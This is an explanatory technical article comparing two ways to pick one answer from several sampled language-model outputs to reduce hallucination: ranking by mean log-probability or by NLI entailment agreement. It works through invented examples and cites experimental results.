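# Ranking Sampled Answers by Log-Probability or by Entailment Agreement to Reduce Hallucination

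## Choosing one answer from several samples

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or go beyond the document a user has asked about. One family of remedies needs no retraining and no outside source of facts. A developer runs the same prompt through the model several times, gives each answer a confidence score, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one, in the hope that confident answers contain fewer hallucinations.

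The score can come from the probability the model assigned to the words as it produced them, or from how much the sampled answers support one another. Researchers have seldom compared these two signals directly for choosing one answer, so much of the evidence for preferring one over the other comes from related tasks.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

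Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares sampling a token to throwing a dart at a line of length one. Each token occupies a piece of the line as long as its probability. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, and the piece it hits determines the next token. A token with probability 0.45 may be the most likely choice, but sampling will still select a different one more than half the time. If the most likely token had probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, all ten would be selected in about one of every 2,900 runs. Two runs of the same prompt therefore tend to diverge early, and since every token becomes context for the next one, a small difference near the start can lead to a different answer.

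Developers usually reshape the line before throwing the dart. The commonest control is temperature, a number T by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they flatten to 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. There is no agreed setting, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes temperature as typically chosen by ad hoc experiment for each application.

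Lowering the temperature makes improbable tokens less likely but doesn't remove any from the vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the implausible tokens together carry 3% of the probability, a 500-token answer is almost certain to include at least one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. But a fixed k doesn't suit every position. Nearly all the probability belongs on one token after "The capital of France is", so a k of 50 lets in 49 poor ones. Hundreds of reasonable continuations may follow "The story begins with", and the same k excludes most of them.

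Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, fixes the share of probability to keep instead of the number of tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. The program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when it is spread across many. Aboulalaâ gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p and describes the method as the default in deployed conversational systems. It removes gibberish better than it removes factual errors. In the Australian example, a p of 0.9 removes Melbourne but leaves Sydney with a one-in-three chance of being sampled.

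Beam search looks for the most probable text by extending several partial answers with every possible token and keeping only the most probable few at each step. It doesn't sample randomly, so it returns the same output for the same input, as noted in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). That output is often poor. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search made GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, repeat itself endlessly on open-ended prompts. Aboulalaâ writes that developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026.

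Beam search can also return several answers, but they are weak candidates for a selection method because they are so similar. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced the chatbot Meena, compares ten beam-search answers to "Why do you like the ocean?" with ten sampled ones. Seven of the beam-search answers are versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it", and the other three are versions of "Why don't you like the ocean?" The sampled answers mention snorkelling, the smell of the beach, huge waves and fish.

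Even greedy decoding varies in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The variation came from the serving software, which processes many users' requests in batches. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. All 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens and then split over the physicist's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". These two wordings are compatible, so a method that compares answers needs a rule for whether to count them as the same.

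### Sample, score, select

Ranking by probability and ranking by agreement follow the same procedure. The developer independently samples N candidate answers to one prompt, a scoring rule gives each candidate a number, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. The Meena chatbot used this procedure in 2020, under the name "sample-and-rank", to make its replies sensible and specific. It drew 20 candidates at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the most probable one. In *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the procedure to reduce hallucination, testing both kinds of score with 5, 10 or 20 candidates.

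A score cannot select a correct answer when every candidate is wrong. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) separates coverage, meaning that the pool contains a good candidate, from identifiability, meaning that something distinguishes that candidate from the rest. More sampling improves only coverage. If each draw is correct with probability q, the chance that N draws include at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − q)^N. When q is 20%, this chance is 67% with five draws and 99% with twenty. When q is near zero, no practical number of draws makes a correct answer likely.

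How much selection can improve on a single attempt depends heavily on the task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems for models to fix. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of them in one attempt. Eight attempts included a correct fix for 79.0%, which is the most a selector could achieve. Their selector reached 76.4%, but it used extra model calls to criticise and compare the candidates, which give more information than a confidence score.

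Recall of obscure facts looks much worse. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions, such as who married whom or which label released a record, and drew 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
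|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no sampling | 21.2% |
| One sampled answer at random | 13.3% |
| Most frequent sampled answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3% |
| Perfect selector | 44.3% |

Sampling at that temperature lowered accuracy by about eight points before any selection, and most of the gains from the two simple rules only made up for that loss. Beating a random sample is therefore weaker evidence for a selection method than beating the greedy answer. The questions were deliberately hard, so the low ceiling may not apply to everyday ones. A model can also encode information about a correct answer that never appears in its samples. In 9% of the questions, a classifier that used the model's internal activations ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 draws.

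### Two standards for a good answer

An answer is faithful if the passage in the prompt supports it, and factual if it is true in the real world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the passage dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factual but unfaithful. The faithful answer would have been 2001, which is false.

Researchers use "hallucination" for either kind of failure. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), for example, refers to both faithfulness hallucinations and factuality hallucinations. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose reserving the word for answers that conflict with the prompt or with the model's training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, because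 its answer is only out of date. However, outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, and *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. A workable convention is to call a statement a hallucination if it is unfaithful to a passage in the prompt or, when the prompt includes no passage, if it is false.

Wan and colleagues count a reply as hallucinated when the passage given to the model does not support it, so their results measure faithfulness to the passage and only indirectly truth. The same applies to the human labels in RAGTruth, a collection of answers to prompts with documents attached. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that under those labels a correct statement can count as a hallucination if the document does not contain it.

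### Flagging wrong answers and ranking rival ones

Most research on confidence scores concerns detection. For example, a company might run a model on a thousand customers' questions, take one answer to each, and have a person check the fifty least confident answers. Within-prompt ranking instead compares answers to the same question, as when a model produces five answers to one customer's question and the company must choose which to send.

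The usual measure of detection is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with both drawn from all the answers in the experiment and ties counting as half. A score that carries no information gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. Some researchers, including Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *OpenHalDet*, their benchmark of hallucination detectors, score risk instead of confidence and measure how often the hallucinated answer scores higher. The resulting number means the same thing.

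A detection experiment usually compares answers to different questions, so a score can do well in it and still be useless for ranking answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If the two kinds of question are equally common, a score that gives every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard question 0.05 has an AUROC of 95%. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so using it to choose among them is no better than choosing at random.

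### Four answers about Elvis Presley

A small invented example makes it possible to follow each score by hand. The question is where Elvis Presley was born, the prompt contains no passage, and the model has produced four candidates:

- A: "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi"
- B: "Presley's birthplace was Tupelo"
- C: "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee"
- D: "Elvis came into the world in Mississippi"

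Candidate C is false.

A developer who has to return one of several sampled answers could rank them by mean log-probability, the average log of the probability the model gave each token in an answer. Another option is to rank them by agreement score, the sum of a candidate's entailment probabilities with the other candidates. A separate classifier, called a natural language inference (NLI) model, estimates the probability that one text entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. A third option is to combine the two measures, as the CoCoA family of scores does. The CoCoA scores are among the 46 that Agnimo and colleagues tested.

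These positions differ partly on how much wording distorts the scores. A sentence's probability depends on both its phrasing and its claim, so a true answer in unusual words may rank below a false one in familiar words. Entailment depends less on phrasing, but several samples from one model can repeat the same mistake, which agreement then favours. Combining the two scores can improve on either alone only if they fail on different answers. There is also disagreement about whether existing experiments show that a score good at detecting hallucinations is also good at ranking answers, and about how much of a score's apparent advantage comes from answer length or from the grader, meaning the person, metric or model that labels answers correct or hallucinated.

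## The case for ranking by mean log-probability

A language model gives every token a probability as it writes, so the material for a confidence score exists as soon as the answer does. For an answer of N tokens, the mean log-probability is

(1/N) Σ log p(s_i | s_before i)

The sum runs over all the answer's tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token s_i given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is negative, or zero when the probability is one, so scores closer to zero mean more confidence. Wan and colleagues rank candidates by this formula and call it "probabilistic certainty".

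### Dividing by length

Without the division, the formula gives the log-probability of the whole answer. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers score low even when every token has a high probability. Suppose a three-token answer has a probability of 60% at each token and a twelve-token answer has 80% at each. The short answer has a total probability of 22% and the long one 7%, so the sum ranks the short answer higher although each of its tokens is less probable. The mean ranks the long answer higher, at −0.22 against −0.51.

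The exponential of the mean log-probability gives the typical token probability, here 80% and 60%. Perplexity is the inverse of that probability, 1.25 and 1.67, so choosing the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the highest mean. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) uses "perplexity" for the negative of the mean, without the exponential, which gives the same ranking.

With invented probabilities, the four answers about Elvis Presley's birthplace score as follows:

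| Candidate | Tokens | Sum of logs | Mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi" | 8 | −4.0 | −0.50 | 1.65 |
| B: "Presley's birthplace was Tupelo" | 7 | −6.3 | −0.90 | 2.46 |
| C: "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee" | 8 | −2.4 | −0.30 | 1.35 |
| D: "Elvis came into the world in Mississippi" | 8 | −9.6 | −1.20 | 3.32 |

Candidate C wins, so the system returns the one false answer. A and C both open with "He was born in", and these words have the same probabilities in both answers because the same text precedes them. The gap of 1.6 between the sums therefore comes entirely from the place names. In that position the model gives "Memphis, Tennessee" about five times the probability of "Tupelo, Mississippi", perhaps because so much writing about Presley places him in Memphis. B and D are true, but they also lose points for their less common wording.

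A developer has to compute every candidate's score in the same way, including at the same temperature, which is easy to overlook. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the log-probability of "Sydney" is −1.20 at temperature 1 and −1.63 at 0.5. Ding (2026), in *JET*, describes a system for choosing among supplied answers that uses the model's original probabilities, with no temperature, top-k or top-p adjustment. The system also leaves out the token that marks the end of the answer.

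### Low cost and few ties

The main advantage of ranking by mean log-probability is that it takes little extra computation. The model has already computed the token probabilities, so the developer only has to add up their logs and divide by the number of tokens. Ranking by entailment agreement also needs an NLI model, which makes errors of its own.

Scoring can take little compute even for answers the model did not write. JET processes the question once, reuses that work for every supplied answer, and adds up each answer's log-probabilities. Ding reports that this reuse, together with a change in memory management, more than halved the running time of two small models on 541 test requests without changing any output. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 test questions, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B reached 85% accuracy on a consumer graphics card when the most likely option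 was taken as its answer. A model from the same family with 0.8 billion parameters reached 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. These figures use summed log-probabilities, not the mean, and MMLU always includes the correct answer among the options, whereas sampled answers may all be wrong.

Mean log-probability also distinguishes between answers to the same question. It depends on each answer's exact wording, so two differently worded answers almost never tie. Agreement scores can easily tie. If a model produces only two answers and they contradict each other, neither supports the other, so agreement can't rank them. Very small differences in log-probability still mean little. When Ding ran one model on two graphics-card software systems, the model's preferred option changed on 328 of the 14,042 questions.

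Mean log-probability also works with a single sample, so a company that can afford only one answer per question can still use it to detect hallucinations. An agreement score needs at least two samples.

The best reason to expect a link between log-probability and hallucination is that a model spreads its probability over more options when it has to guess. If it has learned a date well, it may put 95% of the probability on one token, which gives a log-probability of −0.05. If it has only learned that the event happened in a particular decade, it may spread the probability evenly over ten years, and the year it samples then has a log-probability of about −2.3. Guessing therefore lowers the score on the names and numbers that hallucinations often get wrong. However, the score stays high when the model has firmly learned a wrong fact, as with Memphis. The penalty also shrinks once the guess is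 in the text, because a model that has already written a year can repeat it with near certainty. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the low log-probabilities may therefore be in the reasoning, while the final answer scores well.

Vashurin and colleagues tested keeping the most probable of several sampled answers, and also keeping the one most similar in meaning to the other samples. They sampled at a temperature of 1 from Llama 3.1, Mistral and Falcon 3, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the three models. The numbers are the share of correct answers for MMLU and the maths problems in GSM8K. For the other datasets, they are scores from AlignScore, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how well one text supports another.

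| Test | Greedy answer | Random sample | Most probable sample | Most consistent sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Across these tests and two translation tests, the most probable sample beat a random one in 20 of 21 combinations of model and test, but it beat the greedy answer in only four. Summarisation gave the most encouraging result for probability, because the most probable sample did clearly better on average than the most consistent one on AlignScore, which measures faithfulness by comparing each summary with its source document. The maths result was poor, perhaps because Vashurin and colleagues ranked by total probability,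 which favours short answers and so could reward solutions that skip steps.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) reports less encouraging results, also using total probability. Among 32 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between total probability and correctness averaged about zero on five of six benchmarks. It was positive on the sixth, MATH500, a set of maths problems. Neither experiment shows how well mean log-probability would have done.

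### Confidence in a wording

Mean log-probability measures how predictable a text was to the model. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) considers it a major limitation that the score represents confidence in how the model makes a claim rather than in the claim itself.

The probability a model assigns to its answer measures how likely it is to write that answer, which can differ greatly from how likely the answer is to be correct. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports these probabilities for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat in scenarios such as coin flips and die rolls. For a coin flip, both models gave their answer a probability of at least 99.8%, even when the prompt told them to choose uniformly at random. For a die roll, GPT-4.1 gave its answer 96%, or 92% when told to choose at random, although a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on any given number.

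Factual answers have the same problem, though less obviously. In an example from Vashurin and colleagues, three variants of the answer "Romeo and Juliet" have probabilities of 0.687, 0.045 and 0.030. The first is about 23 times as probable as the last, though all three name the same play. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of every way of expressing it, and the probability of a single answer is only one term of that sum.

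Splitting probability among phrasings can reverse a ranking even when the model gives the right answer more probability overall. Suppose the right answer is Tupelo, and a model puts 60% of its probability on answers that say Tupelo and 40% on answers that say Memphis. If the Tupelo answers divide evenly among ten phrasings and the Memphis answers all use one, each Tupelo phrasing has a probability of 6% and the Memphis answer has 40%, so ranking by probability returns Memphis. Most of the samples would say Tupelo, so a method that grouped the ten phrasings together would have a good chance of getting it right. Holtzman and others described this effect in 2021 as "surface form competition". Dividing log-probability by length doesn't remove it, because answers of equal length keep the same order.

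*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states the complaint as a formal requirement. The confidence c(x, y) in answer y to question x should equal c(x, y′) whenever y and y′ mean the same thing. A score that violates this requirement cannot be a coherent probability that an answer is true. Mean log-probability violates it for almost any two paraphrases. In the Elvis example, A and B both say he was born in Tupelo, but A scores −0.50 and B scores −0.90.

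Breaking the rule matters less for ranking when the candidates share a template. The shared words, such as "He was born in" in A and C, then contribute the same amount to each score, so the order depends on the words that state the facts. A developer can encourage this by asking for answers in a fixed format. This is harder with summaries or conversation, where two good answers may share almost no phrases.

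### One doubtful word in a long sentence

Averaging creates a separate problem, because a hallucination may occupy a single token, and that token affects the mean less in a longer answer. Suppose a model gives a guessed year a probability of 5% and every other token 95%. The year contributes −3.0 to the sum of log-probabilities and each other token contributes −0.05. In a five-token answer the mean is −0.64, which looks doubtful. With the year just as uncertain, the mean is −0.20 in a 20-token answer and −0.08 in a 100-token answer. An answer with no doubtful token would score −0.05.

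Averaging dilutes the effect of an improbable token, so it can rank a guess above a sound answer. A 20-token candidate with slightly unusual wording but no weak point, at 80% probability per token, has a mean log-probability of −0.22. The candidate with the guessed year has a mean of −0.20, so it ranks higher. Adding predictable words around a guess can also raise the mean without making the guess more likely to be correct.

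One fix is to give important tokens more weight. Vashurin and colleagues describe TokenSAR, a 2024 method that removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the text changes. Tokens that change the meaning more get more weight, and the weights add up to one. If the guessed year received half the total weight in the 20-token answer, that answer's score would fall from −0.20 to −1.52. The other candidate would now win, because its tokens all have the same probability and its score would stay at −0.22. But measuring changes in meaning takes a similarity model and one comparison per token, so TokenSAR loses much of the simplicity that made log-probability attractive. It also doesn't fix the confident error about Memphis, because every token in that answer was probable and the score would stay high under any weighting.

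### Contrasting a factual and a non-factual prompt

A repair published in October 2026 deals with phrasing and keeps to one model. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compute the log-probability of the same claim twice, once after a prompt that describes a factual statement and once after a prompt that describes a non-factual one. The score is the difference:

E(y) = log q₁(y) − log q₀(y)

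Here q₁ is the claim's probability after the factual prompt, and q₀ is its probability after the non-factual one. The method divides both log-probabilities by length and averages their difference over five differently worded pairs of prompts.

Subtraction helps because awkward wording should lower both probabilities by a similar amount. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that candidate D has a mean of −1.15 after the factual prompt and −1.25 after the non-factual one, while C has −0.32 and −0.28. D's contrast score is +0.10 and C's is −0.04, so the true answer ranks first although its wording is much less probable. The method works only if the model connects the prompt's description with what it has learned about Presley. If it has learned that he was born in Memphis, the factual prompt will make Memphis more probable too.

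Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements covering six topics, with matching translations in eight languages. They used 12 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They compared it with perplexity and with a method that asks the model whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". The AUROC figures were:

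| Score | English | Hindi | Thai | Average of 8 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 72.4% | 56.0% | 58.4% | 64.4% |
| Contrast between prompts | 77.8% | 58.1% | 60.1% | 68.9% |
| "True" against "False" | 74.4% | 64.0% | 62.8% | 69.4% |

The contrast outperformed perplexity by 4.5 points on average. Asking the model directly did about as well overall, and better in Hindi and Thai, so the results support correcting plain likelihood more strongly than they support this particular correction.

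Further tests showed that the gain came from the subtraction. The factual prompt alone gave an AUROC of 63.1% and the non-factual prompt alone 60.3%, both below plain perplexity, so mentioning truth in the prompt did not help by itself. Using one pair of prompts instead of five reduced the result from 68.9% to 67.3%, and leaving out the division by length made almost no difference. Dividing by length also made little difference to the uncorrected score, as total and mean log-probability both averaged 64.4%. The statements were short, however, so this is weak evidence about paragraphs.

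Srey and colleagues tested detection on ready-made statements, not ranking of sampled answers. The correction should suit ranking because rival answers often differ in wording, but some of its advantage in their tests might come from comparing statements on different subjects. It also takes more compute, because five pairs of prompts require ten extra scoring runs per candidate, or 200 for a pool of 20, though each prompt can be processed once for all candidates.

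### Access to token probabilities

All of these scores need the probability of each token, which is not included in the text of an answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can read the probabilities directly, which is why Vashurin and colleagues chose open-weight models.

Companies that offer models over the internet decide what their interfaces return. Vashurin and colleagues describe services that return only text as quite common. Others have also returned token probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* used those from GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, in its coin and die experiments in 2025. Newer models from OpenAI or its competitors may not return the same information, so a developer needs to check the provider's current documentation for the exact model before building a system around this score.

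Ordinary ranking can work with an interface that reports probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated, but the contrast method and JET need probabilities for text that the developer supplies.

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* notes that when token probabilities are unavailable, a developer can instead ask the question repeatedly and count how often an answer comes back. This works for one-word answers but quickly becomes impractical for sentences. Candidate A has a total probability of 1.8%, so 20 samples would probably not include it. Candidate D would appear about once in 15,000 samples. The developer could also have an open-weight model score the closed model's answers, but the scores would then measure how predictable the text is to the open-weight model, and the method would lose the advantage of needing only one model.

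## The case for ranking by entailment agreement

Counting repeated answers fails for sentences because two samples seldom match word for word. An agreement score compares meanings instead, and gives the highest rank to the candidate that has most in common with the other samples. It can be computed from the text of the samples alone.

### What an NLI model takes in and returns

An NLI model reads a premise and then a hypothesis. It computes a logit for each of three classes: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the premise is "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi" and the hypothesis is "He was born in Mississippi", a good model gives entailment a probability near one. Swapping the two texts should move most of the probability to neutral, because someone born in Mississippi may have been born in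 another town.

Developers can use a ready-made NLI model much smaller than the language model that generated the answers. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) argue that a small model is enough because judging whether one sentence follows from another is much simpler than answering the question. For example, an NLI model can detect that Tupelo and Memphis conflict as answers without having learned where Presley was born.

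Very short answers need the question attached before they can be compared for entailment. "Paris" on its own makes no statement, so it can't entail "The capital of France is Paris". *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore puts the question in front of both answers.

### Adding up the support

Wan and colleagues define the agreement score of candidate s_i as

AS(s_i) = Σ_j Entailment(s_i, s_j)

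The sum runs over all N candidates, so it includes each candidate's comparison with itself. Because any text entails itself, this adds about 1 to every score and does not change the ranking. The figures below omit the self-comparison.

Suppose an NLI model gives the four answers about Elvis Presley these invented entailment probabilities, with the row's answer as the premise and the column's as the hypothesis:

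| Premise | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi" | – | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| B: "Presley's birthplace was Tupelo" | 0.70 | – | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| C: "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee" | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.02 |
| D: "Elvis came into the world in Mississippi" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | – |

A names the town and the state, so it entails both B and D. B names only the town, and A and D follow from it only if Tupelo is in Mississippi, so the model assigns those entailments a lower probability. D names only the state and entails little, and C conflicts with all the other answers.

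The rows add up to 1.92 for A, 1.42 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.21 for D. The system returns A, which is true, whereas mean log-probability returned C. C, the Memphis answer, scores lowest despite its high token probabilities because no other sample agrees with it. If three of the four samples had said Memphis, the system would have returned one of them.

### Which answer is the premise

Wan and colleagues describe the entailment term as the probability that two answers "entail each other", without saying which one is the premise. The choice can change the winner:

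| Candidate | As premise (row sum) | As hypothesis (column sum) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.92** | 0.81 | **1.365** |
| B | 1.42 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| D | 0.21 | **1.67** | 0.94 |

The row sum measures how strongly a candidate implies the other answers, so it favors detailed answers. Ranking by column sum favors cautious ones, because it measures how strongly the other answers imply the candidate. D has the highest column sum because being born in Tupelo, Mississippi, implies being born in Mississippi. D is true but vague for a question about where someone was born. "He was born in the United States" would score even higher, since the Memphis answer also implies it.

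The row sum has a worse fault for reducing hallucination, which is that it can favor an answer with a made-up detail. Suppose the model also produces "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, during a thunderstorm", and the thunderstorm is made up. This answer entails A, B and D as strongly as A entails B and D, so its row sum is about 2.87 and it ranks first. No other answer mentions a thunderstorm, so its column sum is only about 0.13. Averaging the two sums gives it 1.50 and A about 1.87, so A ranks first again.

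Lin and colleagues average the two directions in this way. Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, object that this discards information, because A can entail B without B entailing A. For instance, an average of 0.525 between A and D does not show that one direction scores 0.95 and the other 0.10. For choosing an answer, though, the average at least penalises both vagueness and unsupported detail. Taking "entail each other" literally would mean multiplying the two scores, which also picks A in the original example, by 0.76 to 0.74 for B. A developer who adopts the agreement score should check whether the code averages or multiplies.

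### One meaning in several wordings

The main argument for ranking by agreement is that it counts different wordings of the same claim together. In the earlier example, ten phrasings of Tupelo shared 60% of the probability, and ranking by probability returned Memphis. Ten samples would contain, on average, six Tupelo answers and four Memphis ones. With that split and a perfect NLI model, each Tupelo answer agrees with five others and each Memphis answer with three, so ranking by agreement returns Tupelo.

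Agreement also gives credit for partial support. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Olympia" and "Greece" as answers to the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. These answers are neither the same nor wholly different, and an entailment probability can reflect that because it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The score works with any service that returns text, even one that doesn't return log-probabilities. Lin and colleagues tested theirs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo using only its answers. This is still useful with newer models. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) could not compute a probability score for Llama 4 Maverick because the service they used did not return log-probabilities, but their entailment scores worked on all five models they tested.

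More samples make the agreement score more precise. Suppose 60% of a model's answers support a given candidate. The share that support it has a standard error of about 24 percentage points among four other samples and about 11 among nineteen. A candidate's log-probability stays the same however many other answers the developer draws. Wan and colleagues found that agreement ranking improved as the pool grew from 5 to 20 candidates in their dialogue experiments, while probability ranking changed less. But the gains shrink quickly. Lin and colleagues got good results from three samples, and Bouchard and colleagues found negligible improvement beyond five.

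Extra sampling is also limited because it only measures the model's own preferences more accurately, no matter how many samples are drawn. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, compared confidence based on agreement among samples with a method that also asks the model how much it believes competing claims. With 10 calls to the model, the combined method gave confidence figures closer to the true rate of correct answers than agreement alone did with 100.

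Evidence that agreement helps to choose an answer, as opposed to flagging bad ones, comes from a related method without an NLI model. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, add six trained tokens after each finished answer. The language model's internal representation of those tokens serves as a summary of the answer's meaning, and the system returns the answer whose summary is most similar to the rest. With ten candidates per question, the results were:

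| Model | Short answers: one answer | Short answers: most consistent of ten | TruthfulQA: one answer | TruthfulQA: most consistent of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 72.3% | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 76.8% | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 82.6% | 48.0% | 48.8% |

The short-answer columns give average accuracy on six tests, and the TruthfulQA columns give the share of truthful free-form answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Voting for the most frequent exact answer did about as well on the short tests, so comparing answers by meaning matters more for longer answers, where the gains were smaller. The main comparisons left out mean log-probability. Vashurin and colleagues' trivia results, given earlier, were less encouraging.

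### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss

Decision theory gives both ways of ranking a common form. Minimum Bayes risk is a rule for choosing an output when the right one is unknown. It treats the model's distribution over answers as a description of what the right answer might be, and picks the candidate with the smallest expected loss:

R(y) = E[loss(y, y′)], with y′ drawn from p(· | x)

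Here x is the prompt, y is the candidate and y′ is another answer the model might give. The loss measures how bad it would be to return y if y′ were right.

An exact-match loss is 0 when two strings are identical and 1 otherwise. The risk of returning y is then the probability that the model would write something else, 1 − p(y | x), so the best candidate is the most probable string. Under this loss, "Presley's birthplace was Tupelo" and "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee" are equally bad substitutes for "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi".

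A loss based on meaning charges less for a paraphrase. If s(y, y′) is a similarity between 0 and 1, the loss can be 1 − s(y, y′), and a set of samples gives an estimate of the risk:

R(y) ≈ 1 − (1/N) Σ_j s(y, s_j)

When s is an entailment probability, the candidate with the lowest estimated risk has the highest agreement score. Vashurin and colleagues derive both results. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that self-consistency, which takes a majority vote on final answers, is another special case. Its loss depends only on whether two final answers match, not on the reasoning before them.

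The exact-match result applies to an answer's total probability and no longer holds when log-probability is divided by length. The three-token and twelve-token answers compared earlier have exact-match risks of 78% and 93%, so minimizing that risk selects the short answer, while ranking by mean log-probability selects the long one. Kuhn and colleagues write that the mean has had empirical success but "little theoretical justification". This leaves a gap in the argument for the mean but doesn't show that it selects worse answers.

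The loss also helps decide which direction of entailment to test. If a false detail is worse than a missing one, the loss should rise when other samples fail to support what the candidate asserts, so the other samples should be the premises. If an incomplete answer is worse, the candidate should be the premise. A developer who cares about both can average the two directions or weight one more heavily.

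The rule's guarantee depends on two assumptions. The model's distribution has to match the truth reasonably well, since an error that most samples repeat will have the lowest risk. The similarity measure also has to be sensitive to the differences that matter. Bertsch and colleagues report that translation systems that chose outputs with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, made more errors in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to them. An NLI model that scores two answers as equivalent when their dates differ would cause the same problem.

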